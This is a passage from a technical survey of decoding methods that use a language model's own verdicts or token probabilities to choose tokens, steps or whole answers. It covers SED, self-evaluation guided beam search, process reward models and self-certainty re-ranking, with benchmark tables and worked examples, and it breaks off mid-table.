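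The joint training also improved the model's answers even without SED. Luo and colleagues compared this training, which used an equal mix of writing and evaluation examples, with the same number of steps on the writing examples alone. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B with greedy decoding reached 32.6% after writing-only training and 37.2% after joint training. Extra writing practice can't explain the difference, because the jointly trained model saw only about half as many writing examples. The researchers suggest that learning to recognise flawed answers helps a model avoid them.

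More recent work on reinforcement learning supports this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models either only to answer questions or only to judge their own answers. The judging runs gave no reward for writing a correct answer. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was nonetheless about the same:

| Model size | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
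|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens per answer. Training to answer changed the three models' accuracy at judging a different model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. A model that has improved at solving problems may therefore still be a poor evaluator for SED. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used the model's own current answers as judging examples, half of them right and half wrong, which matches what an evaluator has to judge during decoding.

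*LaSeR* (2025) lets a model score its own answer with almost no extra computation and no second prompt. It adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning that trains the model so that the probability it gives one preset token at the end of the answer reflects whether the answer is right.

### The results on three tests

Luo and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each test. In the table below, the last four columns are for the jointly trained models, and SED uses the ratio rule. The entropy rule did slightly worse in eight of the nine cases. The standard errors are rough calculations from the reported accuracies.

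| Model | Test | Greedy, trained only to write | Greedy | Beam search | SED | SED's lead over beam search, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | XieZhi | 25.1 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 2.2 |
| Falcon-7B | HotpotQA | 72.5 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 0.7 |
| Falcon-7B | GSM8K | 16.7 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | XieZhi | 30.4 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 41.5 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | HotpotQA | 79.4 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 0.8 |
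| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 32.6 | 37.2 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | XieZhi | 29.4 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HotpotQA | 80.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 46.2 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 1.3 |

Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rises 9.5 points, from 32.6% to 42.1%. Training accounts for 4.6 points and the switch from greedy decoding to SED for the other 4.9. Beam search with three beams achieves about half of the gain from decoding, 2.5 points less than SED.

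An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For accuracies of 42.1% and 39.6% on 1,000 questions each, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each accuracy and 2.2 points for the difference. SED's 2.5-point lead is therefore 1.1 standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce. The 7.9-point lead on XieZhi is 3.7 standard errors and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

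These calculations treat the two accuracies as independent, which overstates the uncertainty if both decoders answered the same questions. If only one of SED and beam search was correct on 200 of the 1,000 GSM8K questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points and SED's lead would be 1.8 standard errors. We can't tell from the published accuracies how often this happened. SED matched or beat beam search in all nine comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. The comparisons aren't independent, because the three models answered the same questions on each test, but the consistency makes it unlikely that the overall advantage is due to chance.

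SED seems to help more when a single token determines more of the answer. When the branch point on XieZhi is the option letter, SED writes an explanation for each leading option and then evaluates it. In one example, about what Sun Yat-sen's "Three People's Principles" leave out, greedy decoding chose option D and then generated a justification for it, while SED switched to the correct answer, B. A user could get much the same effect without a special decoder by asking the model about each option in turn. However, Gemma-7B did no better with SED than with beam search on XieZhi, so being able to branch on the options doesn't guarantee a gain.

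HotpotQA offers less room for improvement because greedy decoding already gets most answers right. In one published example, the question is what distinction a former basketball player holds. Greedy decoding names the player, Muggsy Bogues, then starts a new line and gives his name as the answer. SED replaces the line break with a sentence that returns to the question, and the model then identifies him as the shortest player in NBA history.

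### Why the lookahead must match the final text

A self-evaluation score describes one completion. It is a good guide to choosing a token only if the decoder then writes the same completion or a similar one. Suppose beam search extends a candidate token into a correct completion, which the evaluator scores at 0.8. If the decoder then commits to that token and continues greedily, it may diverge from the scored completion two words later and reach a wrong answer that the evaluator never scored.

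Luo and colleagues tested this by using different decoding rules for the lookahead and for the final text, with α at 1. These are Llama-2-7B's accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Rule for the final text | Without SED | Greedy lookahead | Beam-search lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.2 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
| Beam search | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Top-p sampling | 34.2 | 33.7 | 34.4 |

With greedy decoding, greedy lookahead added 4.4 points, reaching 41.6%, while beam-search lookahead added only 0.6, reaching 37.8%, even though beam search produces better answers on its own. When beam search produced the final text, beam-search lookahead did better, at 41.2% against 38.8%. These differences are modest, at 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors respectively, but HotpotQA showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

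Neither kind of lookahead helped much when the final text came from sampling. A sampler can follow the same token with many different texts, so the token's value is an average over all of them. Luo and colleagues didn't test a sampled lookahead, but one sampled completion per candidate would give a very noisy estimate of that average. Even with a perfect evaluator, a decoder would need around 400 completions of each token to separate success rates of about 50% and 57% by two standard errors. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because each token has only one greedy completion.

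### How close this comes to re-ranking

After the last branch point, greedy decoding determines every remaining token, so each of the k candidates leads to exactly one finished answer, which the decoder has already generated and scored. Choosing a token at that branch point means re-ranking k complete answers that share an opening, with a small bonus for more probable tokens.

The earlier branch points work in nearly the same way. At the first one, the completion from the most probable token is the greedy answer. Once the decoder has chosen a token, it follows that token's completion until the next branch point. The most probable token there continues the same completion, so the current answer is again one of the candidates, with the same self-evaluation score as before. The other candidates have lower token probabilities, so the decoder can choose one of them only if its self-evaluation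 score is higher.

The self-evaluation score of the current answer therefore never decreases as decoding moves from the plain greedy answer to the final one. With α = 1, the final answer scores highest of all the completions the decoder has written. Five branch points with five candidates each produce at most 5 + 4 × 4 = 21 different completions, because one candidate at each point after the first repeats an existing answer.

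SED with greedy lookahead is thus a form of re-ranking in which the scores also decide where the next candidates branch off. This might produce better candidates than independent sampling, because it keeps an opening that the evaluator scores highly and varies what follows. It might also produce worse ones, because all later candidates inherit any mistake in that opening. If the evaluator overrates a wrong answer early on, the rest of the search will concentrate around that answer.

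Luo and colleagues compared SED only with greedy decoding, beam search, single answers from top-p sampling and, for Llama-2-7B, DoLa, a decoder that contrasts the predictions of different layers of the model. They did not sample 21 answers from the same trained model, score them with the same verdict prompt and keep the best, which would settle whether choosing individual tokens is a good way to use the verdicts. They also did not test a majority vote over those samples, though voting alone can raise accuracy on GSM8K a great deal, as it did for PaLM-540B. SED's results are evidence that trained verdicts can improve on greedy decoding and beam search, but they leave open whether the verdicts should be used to choose individual tokens.

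### A related search with a vote to compare against

*PRISM* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include majority votes in its tests of a similar procedure on diffusion language models. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes, instead of writing from left to right. Each pass predicts every blank at once, so the decoder can get a rough completion at any time without writing further.

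PRISM begins with 16 partial answers. It scores them only after a warm-up, because early completions are unstable, which is another form of the mismatch between lookahead and final text. It then completes each answer, prompts the same model for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the solution is correct, and keeps the answers with the highest probability of "Yes". It makes variants of these by blanking out some of the tokens the model is least confident about. At the end it takes a majority vote among up to eight finished answers.

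With LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Passes through the model, not counting verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.6% | 256 |
| Vote of 4 | 69.3% | 1,024 |
| Vote of 8 | 82.7% | 2,048 |
| Vote of 16 | 87.5% | 4,096 |
| PRISM, 8 final answers | 85.3% | 1,048 |

PRISM was more accurate than a vote among 8 answers while using about half the passes, though a vote among 16 was still more accurate. When Bai and colleagues replaced the self-evaluation scores with random choices, accuracy fell to 81.6%, so the scores contributed 3.7 of the 17.7 points that PRISM gained over a single answer. The other 14 points came from starting with several answers and voting at the end. When the final vote was among two or four answers, random choices lowered accuracy by 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively.

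This suggests that a model's verdicts on its own unfinished work are useful, but only to a limited extent. It also shows that comparing this kind of search only with a single answer can be misleading. However, PRISM ends with a vote, and its models work differently from those in SED, so the 3.7 points can't be applied directly to SED.

### What one token is worth

Even a perfect evaluator can raise the success rate only as much as the candidates differ. Yang and colleagues' continuations directly estimate g from the discussion of branching, the success rate after the best candidate minus the success rate after the most probable one. At their high-entropy positions, g averaged about 3.5 points. The best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average, and by more than 14 points at one position in ten. The problems were of intermediate difficulty for the model, so the success rate could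 either rise or fall.

The true differences are probably smaller than the measured ones. With 128 continuations and a success rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points. Even if five candidates were equally good, their highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 10 points on average. Measured gaps between best and worst, and measured values of g, are therefore usually too large.

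But some of the variation is real, because Yang and colleagues could predict it. They trained linear probes on the model's activations after it had processed a candidate token but before it wrote any continuation. The best of many versions scored 58.7% at ranking pairs of candidates on unseen problems, compared with 50% for probes that used randomly chosen activations.

On 100 new problems, a probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution. The share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 50.2% with ordinary sampling to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Taking the most probable token at the same positions gained 0.35 points, and picking a plausible candidate at random gained 1.6, both within the margin of error.

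A cap of five branch points may suit short answers better than long ones. On XieZhi, one letter can decide the whole answer. In a solution of thousands of tokens, the average uncertain token changes the chance of success by a few percentage points at most, and the model has many later chances to correct a poor choice or spoil a good one. A decoder would have to choose well many times to make a large difference, and generating full completions at every uncertain token would be very slow.

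### Looking less far ahead

Several later methods also try candidate tokens before choosing one, but omit the full completion, the verdict or both. *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to code generation. When the entropy exceeds a threshold learned for each model, the decoder greedily extends each of the three most probable tokens by about five more. It then chooses the candidate whose continuation has the highest average log-probability, without prompting for a verdict.

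Across nine models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average gains over greedy decoding, in percentage points, were:

| Test | AdaDec | Beam search, width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| MBPP+ (short functions) | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| DevEval (code within larger projects) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

AdaDec paused at fewer than 7% of tokens on average. On HumanEval+, its advantage over beam search was less than one problem out of 164. The advantage was larger on the other two tests, although much of it came from a few models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, whose score on MBPP+ rose from 9.5% to 30.4%. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding the repetitive loops that greedy decoding can fall into, since He and colleagues observed that some models finished sooner with AdaDec. A five-token lookahead can show whether a line of code is taking a sensible form, but not whether the program will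 pass its tests, so it serves a different purpose from SED's evaluation of a finished answer.

*Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shortens the lookahead the most. At every position, the decoder samples three candidate tokens and runs the model one step on each. A small additional network, the router, compares the resulting activations and picks one token. Reinforcement learning trains the router and the language model together, rewarding them when the final answer is right. The router thus learns which activations lead to correct answers, although it picks each token before any branch is completed.

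On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 75.0% with this method, compared with 66.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Looking two tokens ahead instead of one raised the score only to 75.5%. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, so some of the improvement could come from more answers finishing within the limit. The decoder processes three tokens for every one it keeps, so a vote among three ordinary answers would be a natural comparison.

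The router has an advantage over the next-token probabilities because it uses the model's state after each candidate token. Yin and colleagues tested this on artificial problems in which the model had to find a path through a network of numbered points, writing each number digit by digit. Routing reached the right target in 96.7% of cases, and ordinary decoding in 91.4%. Probes also predicted the target much better from the activations after the correct digit than from those before it. Processing a single candidate token can therefore provide some information about where it leads, at least when the model has been trained on the task.

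## Scoring reasoning steps instead of tokens

A reasoning step such as "8 glasses at $5 cost $40" makes a claim that an evaluator can check without seeing the rest of the answer, whereas a single token such as "So" is neither right nor wrong until something follows it. In the self-evaluation guided beam search of Xie and colleagues, the model judges each step in this way as it writes.

### How the search works

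A step is either a sentence of written reasoning or a line of a Python program. In the program version, the computer runs the finished program to get the answer, so the model can set up the calculation wrongly but can't slip in the arithmetic. The search keeps k partial solutions and repeats four operations:

1. The model samples n possible next steps for each partial solution, which gives k × n candidates.
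2. The same model receives each candidate in a second prompt, which asks whether the newest step is (A) Correct or (B) Incorrect. The probability of "A" is the correctness score, C.
3. The search combines C with the step probability, P, which is the probability the model gave the step while writing it.
4. It keeps k of the candidates and discards the rest.

The combined score of a partial solution is a product over its steps:

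E = Π P(step)ᵃ · C(step)ᵇ, with a + b = 1

Xie and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so each step multiplies the total by √(P · C). The search samples k candidates to keep, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ). When the temperature τ is zero, this becomes ordinary beam search, which keeps the k highest-scoring candidates.

The second prompt includes a few hand-written examples of judged solutions. When an example explains a verdict, the explanation comes after the letter, so the model chooses A or B before explaining anything. The examples also mark a step as correct if it follows properly from an earlier mistake. In one, a miscalculated number of CDs gets a B, but the next line, which states the resulting answer, gets an A. The earlier mistake still lowers the solution's score because its low score stays in the product.

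### One round with two partial solutions

Take k = 2, n = 2 and the question about 16 glasses at $5, where every second glass costs only 60% of that. All the probabilities here are invented. After the first round, the search holds two partial solutions:

- A: "Every second glass costs $3." With P = 0.30 and C = 0.90, its score is √0.27 = 0.520.
- B: "16 glasses at $5 cost $80." With P = 0.40 and C = 0.70, its score is √0.28 = 0.529.

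The model then samples two next steps for each:

| Continues | Next step | Step probability | Correctness score | Combined score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.292 |
| A | "16 × $3 = $48" | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| B | "60% of $80 is $48" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.187 |
| B | "8 glasses cost $2 less, saving $16" | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.189 |

The first combined score is 0.520 × √(0.35 × 0.90) = 0.292. At zero temperature, the search keeps the first and last candidates, which both lead to the right answer, $64. If it used only the step probabilities, it would keep the two that lead to $48.

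A higher temperature makes the choice much more random. To get several varied programs to vote on an answer, Xie and colleagues started τ at 0.5 and halved it after every step. At τ = 0.25, the search in this example keeps the best candidate 63% of the time and the worst 42% of the time, whereas a uniformly random draw would keep each 50% of the time. Scores also shrink as more steps multiply into them, which pushes the values of exp(E/τ) closer together, so later choices would become almost uniformly random without the halving.

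### How much the verdicts contribute

The main experiments used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with k = 5 and n = 16, so the model judged up to 80 candidates at every step. At zero temperature, with the search returning a single program, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.2%. On six other tests of word problems, dates and counting, the search beat the best single-program baseline by 0.1 to 5.9 points. The smallest gain was on a counting test where the baseline already reached 96.7%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a confident model samples nearly identical steps, which leaves the search little to choose from.

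The GSM8K gain is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it, but the search also used roughly 90 times as many tokens as the single program. Xie and colleagues repeated the search with only one of the two scores:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single program, no search | 72.0% |
| Search using only the correctness score | 74.5% |
| Search using only the step probability | 77.1% |
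| Search using both | 80.2% |

Searching by step probability without verdicts accounts for 5.1 of the 8.2 points. Using the verdicts adds the other 3.1, which is 1.9 standard errors if the two accuracies are independent.

The correctness score did worse alone, even though it separated right programs from wrong ones better than the step probability did. That separation was measured across different questions, where a score can do well by being high on easy questions and low on hard ones. This doesn't help a search that compares candidates for the same question. Choosing five candidates out of 80 also favours steps that the model overrates. The step probability may limit this by ruling out steps that the model would rarely write.

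Step probability matters more here than token probability does in Luo and colleagues' method, because the probabilities of sampled steps can differ by a large factor.

### What the scores caught and missed

Xie and colleagues found that, in individual solutions, the correctness score exposed faulty logic better than the step probability did. In one problem, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight. A wrong program added the 2 pounds instead of subtracting them, and gave a combined weight of 627 pounds instead of 623. Compared with the average of three GPT-4 verdicts, Codex scored the faulty line too high and the harmless line after it too low. A search that relies on Codex's scores could therefore keep the mistake for another step before penalising it. GPT-4 wasn't fully reliable either, since its three verdicts on the faulty line varied widely.

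Abrupt jumps in reasoning also received low scores. One solution argued that Columbus was Italian and the Portuguese Empire was Portuguese, so Portugal's rulers didn't fund his voyage. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from those two premises.

Other low scores had little to do with logic. A program about yarn gave the right answer, 273 yards, but scored low, apparently because it stored the fraction 1/4 in a variable named "yarn_mariah", as if it were a length. Phrases like "it seems" also tended to lower the score.

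The opposite failure is a plausible chain that ends in the wrong answer. When asked whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, the model answered no, reasoning that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. The steps scored highly, but the reference answer is yes, because Freya is a goddess of both war and love. Each step is true, but the model misinterpreted an ambiguous question, and a check of individual steps is unlikely to reveal that error.

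### Judging partial or completed solutions

Luo and colleagues complete every candidate before judging it, so the model has to write many more steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the search considers 80 candidates at each. Judging the candidates as they stand requires the model to write 800 steps. Completing each one first requires 80 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 4,400 steps, 5.5 times as many.

Completing the solution before scoring a step gives the evaluator a final answer to judge. It can substitute that answer back into the question or detect an impossible result, such as a negative price. But the completion may contain new mistakes, which can give a good step a low score.

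*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same trained verifier that scored the branches in entropy-gated branching. Re-ranking eight completed solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7% over 23 sets of mathematics problems. The best beam search over partial solutions gave 71.9%, a difference within the range of chance, and generated considerably more text. Increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 in a search that kept only the best one didn't help.

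The verifier's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues interpret the lower correlation as a sign that the verifier is less reliable at that point, but part of the difference is unavoidable. If a partial solution has a 60% chance of success, even a perfect score can't predict with certainty whether its final answer will be correct. The lower correlation still matters for a search that has to discard candidates early.

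A more recent method, from *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), discards partial solutions gradually, using the model's own scores and no extra training. The largest search starts with 128 solutions and pauses every 2,048 tokens. At each pause, the model sees the unfinished solutions in groups of four and rates how likely each is to reach a correct answer. It repeats this for three random groupings, and the search then drops the lowest-scoring quarter. After four pauses, about 41 of the 128 would remain if none had finished earlier. The model completes the remaining solutions, then scores all the completed solutions to choose one.

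Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B against a trained step verifier, ThinkPRM-1.5B, and against DeepConf, which uses token probabilities. On AIME 2024, the search reached about the same peak accuracy as DeepConf. On 131 recent programming problems, it beat the better of the two by 10 points, though ThinkPRM was probably at a disadvantage there because it was trained on mathematics. The search used the model's scores both to drop weak partial solutions and to choose among finished ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of the two. Scoring each partial solution up to three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across two models and three tests, so a single score for unfinished work is evidently noisy. Repeated scoring doesn't help where the model consistently prefers a wrong solution to a right one, and the search's accuracy remained below the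 share of questions with at least one right solution.

Pausing after a fixed number of tokens also avoids having to identify steps. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to outline a whole argument in unstructured text, which makes step-level search hard to apply to them. Where steps are clear, *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) supports branching between them, because it found that branches started at the end of a step differed more from each other than branches started at random positions inside one. This doesn't count against branching at uncertain tokens, since few random positions are uncertain.

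### Whether "correct so far" is the right question

A reasoning step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player might begin with 4 + 9 = 13. The sum is right, but the remaining 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24. Starting with 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 6, 9 and 13, and (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. An evaluator that checks only correctness should give both first steps the highest score.

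Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) made this objection in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, calling Xie and colleagues' score "future-agnostic". They proposed scoring a partial solution by its chance of reaching the right answer. They trained the scorer by labelling each partial solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, then minimising the squared error. If 30 of 100 solutions with the same opening end correctly, the error for that opening is lowest when its score is 0.30, its success rate. In the Game of 24, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of puzzles with greedy decoding and 11.7% with a vote among 100 samples. Guided by the trained scorer, with 20 candidates per step, it solved 78.7%. The game suits the method unusually well because it has so many correct moves that can't lead to a solution.

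The chance of success can also be misleading, since a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained verifiers on step labels from three sources. They tested how well each verifier found the first mistake in a solution, and how well it chose among eight solutions:

| Source of the labels | Solutions labelled | Finding mistakes (F1) | Accuracy when choosing among 8 |
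|---|---|---|---|
| Whether completions reached the right answer | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a larger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgments | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes. The order reversed for choosing answers, but those differences are small, and a majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. How to score steps therefore depends on the purpose. Someone relying on the reasoning needs correct steps, but when decoding only has to produce the right final answer, a flawed step can still be useful if it helps reach that answer.

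Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, added a bonus to the score based on how much the latest step changes the chance of success. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 60% to 55% and another, in a different partial solution, raises it from 30% to 50%. A search that uses only the current chance ranks the first solution higher, although its latest step did harm. Setlur and colleagues measure the change with a different model from the one writing the solution. That model must be neither too strong nor too weak, because a very strong model succeeds from any starting point and a very weak one from none, so in both cases all steps seem to make no difference.

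### Scoring a partial solution by how much it helps

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, apply a similar idea to whole partial solutions. They define the gain of a partial solution p as

gain(p) = P(right answer | question, p) − P(right answer | question)

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time from scratch and 70% of the time when given p, the gain is 40 percentage points. If p is a misleading start, the gain is negative.

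To estimate gains, the researchers collected 20,000 solutions that seven models had written to problems from the MATH training set, and cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length. Six small models, most with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, continued each partial solution eight times. The researchers rescaled each model's gains to a common range, averaged them and compared partial solutions to the same problem, which produced 280,000 pairs. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter evaluator to give the more helpful partial solution in each pair a higher score. Because the evaluator was trained for this task, its results don't show that a model could estimate gains from prompting alone.

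Zhou and colleagues used it to guide beam search, and compared it with three other trained evaluators built on the same model. These are accuracies on MATH-500, in per cent, with 4 or 100 candidates per round:

| Evaluator's training | Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | Qwen2.5-3B, 100 | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 66.4 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 23.0 |
| Chance of success | 65.6 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
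| Link between steps and final result | 67.6 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 65.6 |
| Gain | 71.8 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 73.6 |

The gain-trained evaluator did best in all 16 combinations of model, test and number of candidates, including those on a second test, GAOKAO2023. With Llama, the correctness-trained evaluator did much worse as the number of candidates grew, probably because it overrated more of them.

The table can't show that gain is a better target than the chance of success, because both always rank two partial solutions to the same question in the same order. Gain subtracts the chance of solving the question from scratch, which is the same for both solutions and so cancels when they are compared. If the chances of success are 70% and 20%, the difference is 50 points whether or not one first subtracts 30 from each. All the training pairs compare solutions to the same question, so the advantage must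 come from something else, such as averaging over six models or training on pairs. Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress subtracts a different starting chance for each partial solution, so the starting chances don't cancel.

The correctness baseline is also an imperfect test of correctness. Its labels came from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that marks each step by whether completions from it reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found such labels much worse than human ones for locating mistakes, so an evaluator trained on human judgments would be a fairer comparison.

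Zhou and colleagues' measurements also help explain why early pruning is risky. The average gain rose steadily with length in solutions that ended correctly. In those that ended wrongly, it stayed near zero at first and fell sharply only later, so a failing solution often looks harmless early on. The gain also depended on which model continued the solution, so a partial solution that helps a weak model may add nothing for a strong one. The partial solutions that helped were more consistent across models of similar ability.

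For self-evaluation, the cleanest comparison would be to show one untrained model the same partial solutions and ask it, in separate prompts, whether the work is correct so far, as Xie and colleagues do, and how likely the work is to reach the right answer, as Buvanesh and colleagues do. One could then sample many completions of each partial solution to see which score better predicts success.

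## Using the model's own probabilities as the score

Getting a verdict on each candidate means running the model again. Scoring candidates with the probabilities the model already computed while writing them avoids this extra run. This works if the model tends to assign higher probability to correct text than to incorrect text.

### Perplexity and self-certainty

The product of a text's token probabilities shrinks with every token, so decoders usually correct for length. Perplexity does this by averaging:

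PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest average log-probability.

Take the question about the 16 glasses again. Suppose the model has written "Every second glass costs $3, so the total is" and samples two continuations (the probabilities are invented):

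| Continuation | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 × $3 = $48" (wrong) | 0.50, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| "8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64" (right) | 0.40, 0.95, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95, 0.99, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.22 |

For the wrong continuation, the logarithms add up to −1.232, so its perplexity is exp(1.232/5) = 1.28. This continuation has the higher product because it is shorter, while the right one has the lower perplexity. But averaging means that high-probability tokens can offset a low-probability one. If the wrong continuation repeats its mistake by adding ". He pays $48 in total", and each of these six tokens has a probability of 0.99, its perplexity falls to 1.12, which is lower than the right continuation's.

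Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that uses the whole distribution at each position, and not only the probability of the chosen token:

SC = −(1/(nV)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V · pᵢⱼ)

V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. Self-certainty is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the distribution moves away from uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 give a self-certainty of 0.16, while 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 give 1.24.

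This average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so with a real vocabulary the score depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the many thousands of tokens it will never choose. Even with four tokens, changing the last three probabilities to 0.098, 0.001 and 0.001 raises the score from 1.24 to 2.67, although the most likely token stays at 0.90. Self-certainty has the advantage that it hardly varied with answer length in Kang and colleagues' tests, whereas perplexity and the other measures they tried favoured longer answers.

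### Re-ranking finished answers

Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared several ways of choosing one. They set aside samples from which a program could not extract an answer, so the natural baseline is the first sample that has one. These are the accuracies in per cent, with 32 samples on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the other tests:

| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
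|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample with an answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.3 | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |

Self-certainty beat perplexity on all four tests, and the majority vote beat both. Perplexity also benefited little from extra samples. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 53.3% with 8 samples to 52.0% with 64, while the majority vote's rose from 58.6% to 63.4%.

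The two kinds of information can be combined. Kang and colleagues rank the N samples by self-certainty and give the sample at rank r a vote of weight

v(r) = (N − r + 1)ᵖ

With p = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large p the top-ranked sample alone determines the answer. The paper's example is the glasses question. Of six samples ranked by self-certainty, the first answered $12.50, the next two $64 and the last three $50. Self-certainty alone selects $12.50, and a majority vote selects $50. With p = 1, the weights total 6 for $12.50, 5 + 4 = 9 for $64 and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for $50, so the method selects $64, the correct answer.

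Such rescues are rare. Averaged over all tests and sample sizes, the best setting of p raised accuracy from 56.2% to 56.5%, and p = 2 lowered it to 55.7%. The researchers also tried a similar rule that averages the self-certainty of all samples sharing an answer and chooses the answer with the highest average. It did far worse, with accuracy on MATH falling to 32.9% with 64 samples. Under that rule, an answer that appears in only one sample can win if the model is overconfident in it.

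Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible, as in writing code, because two correct programs seldom match word for word. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty out of 64 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 19.1% with greedy decoding to 21.9%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 52.1% to 55.4%.

### Why the most probable text can be wrong

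The main objection to all these scores is that fluent wrong text can be more probable than correct text. Luo and colleagues' paper opens with an example, the GSM8K problem whose outcome depended on whether the model wrote "8" or an opening bracket. A model learns to predict what people write, and a common mistake may be easier to predict than an unusual but correct step. A correct idea that people can phrase in ten ways also has its probability split among ten texts, so none of them is especially likely.

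Searching harder for probable text can reduce accuracy. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled complete GSM8K answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Accuracy was 79.5% with 5 samples, 78.2% with 10 and 76.1% with 40, compared with 79.8% for greedy decoding. Kang and colleagues found that selecting by perplexity improved accuracy on the same test with the same model. This may be because they excluded samples without an answer. Those samples were often repetitive or stopped early, and they tended to have low perplexity.

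The problem persists in a newer reasoning model. Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, choosing among four samples:

| Test | Single sample | Lowest perplexity of 4 | Majority vote of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (100 questions) | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
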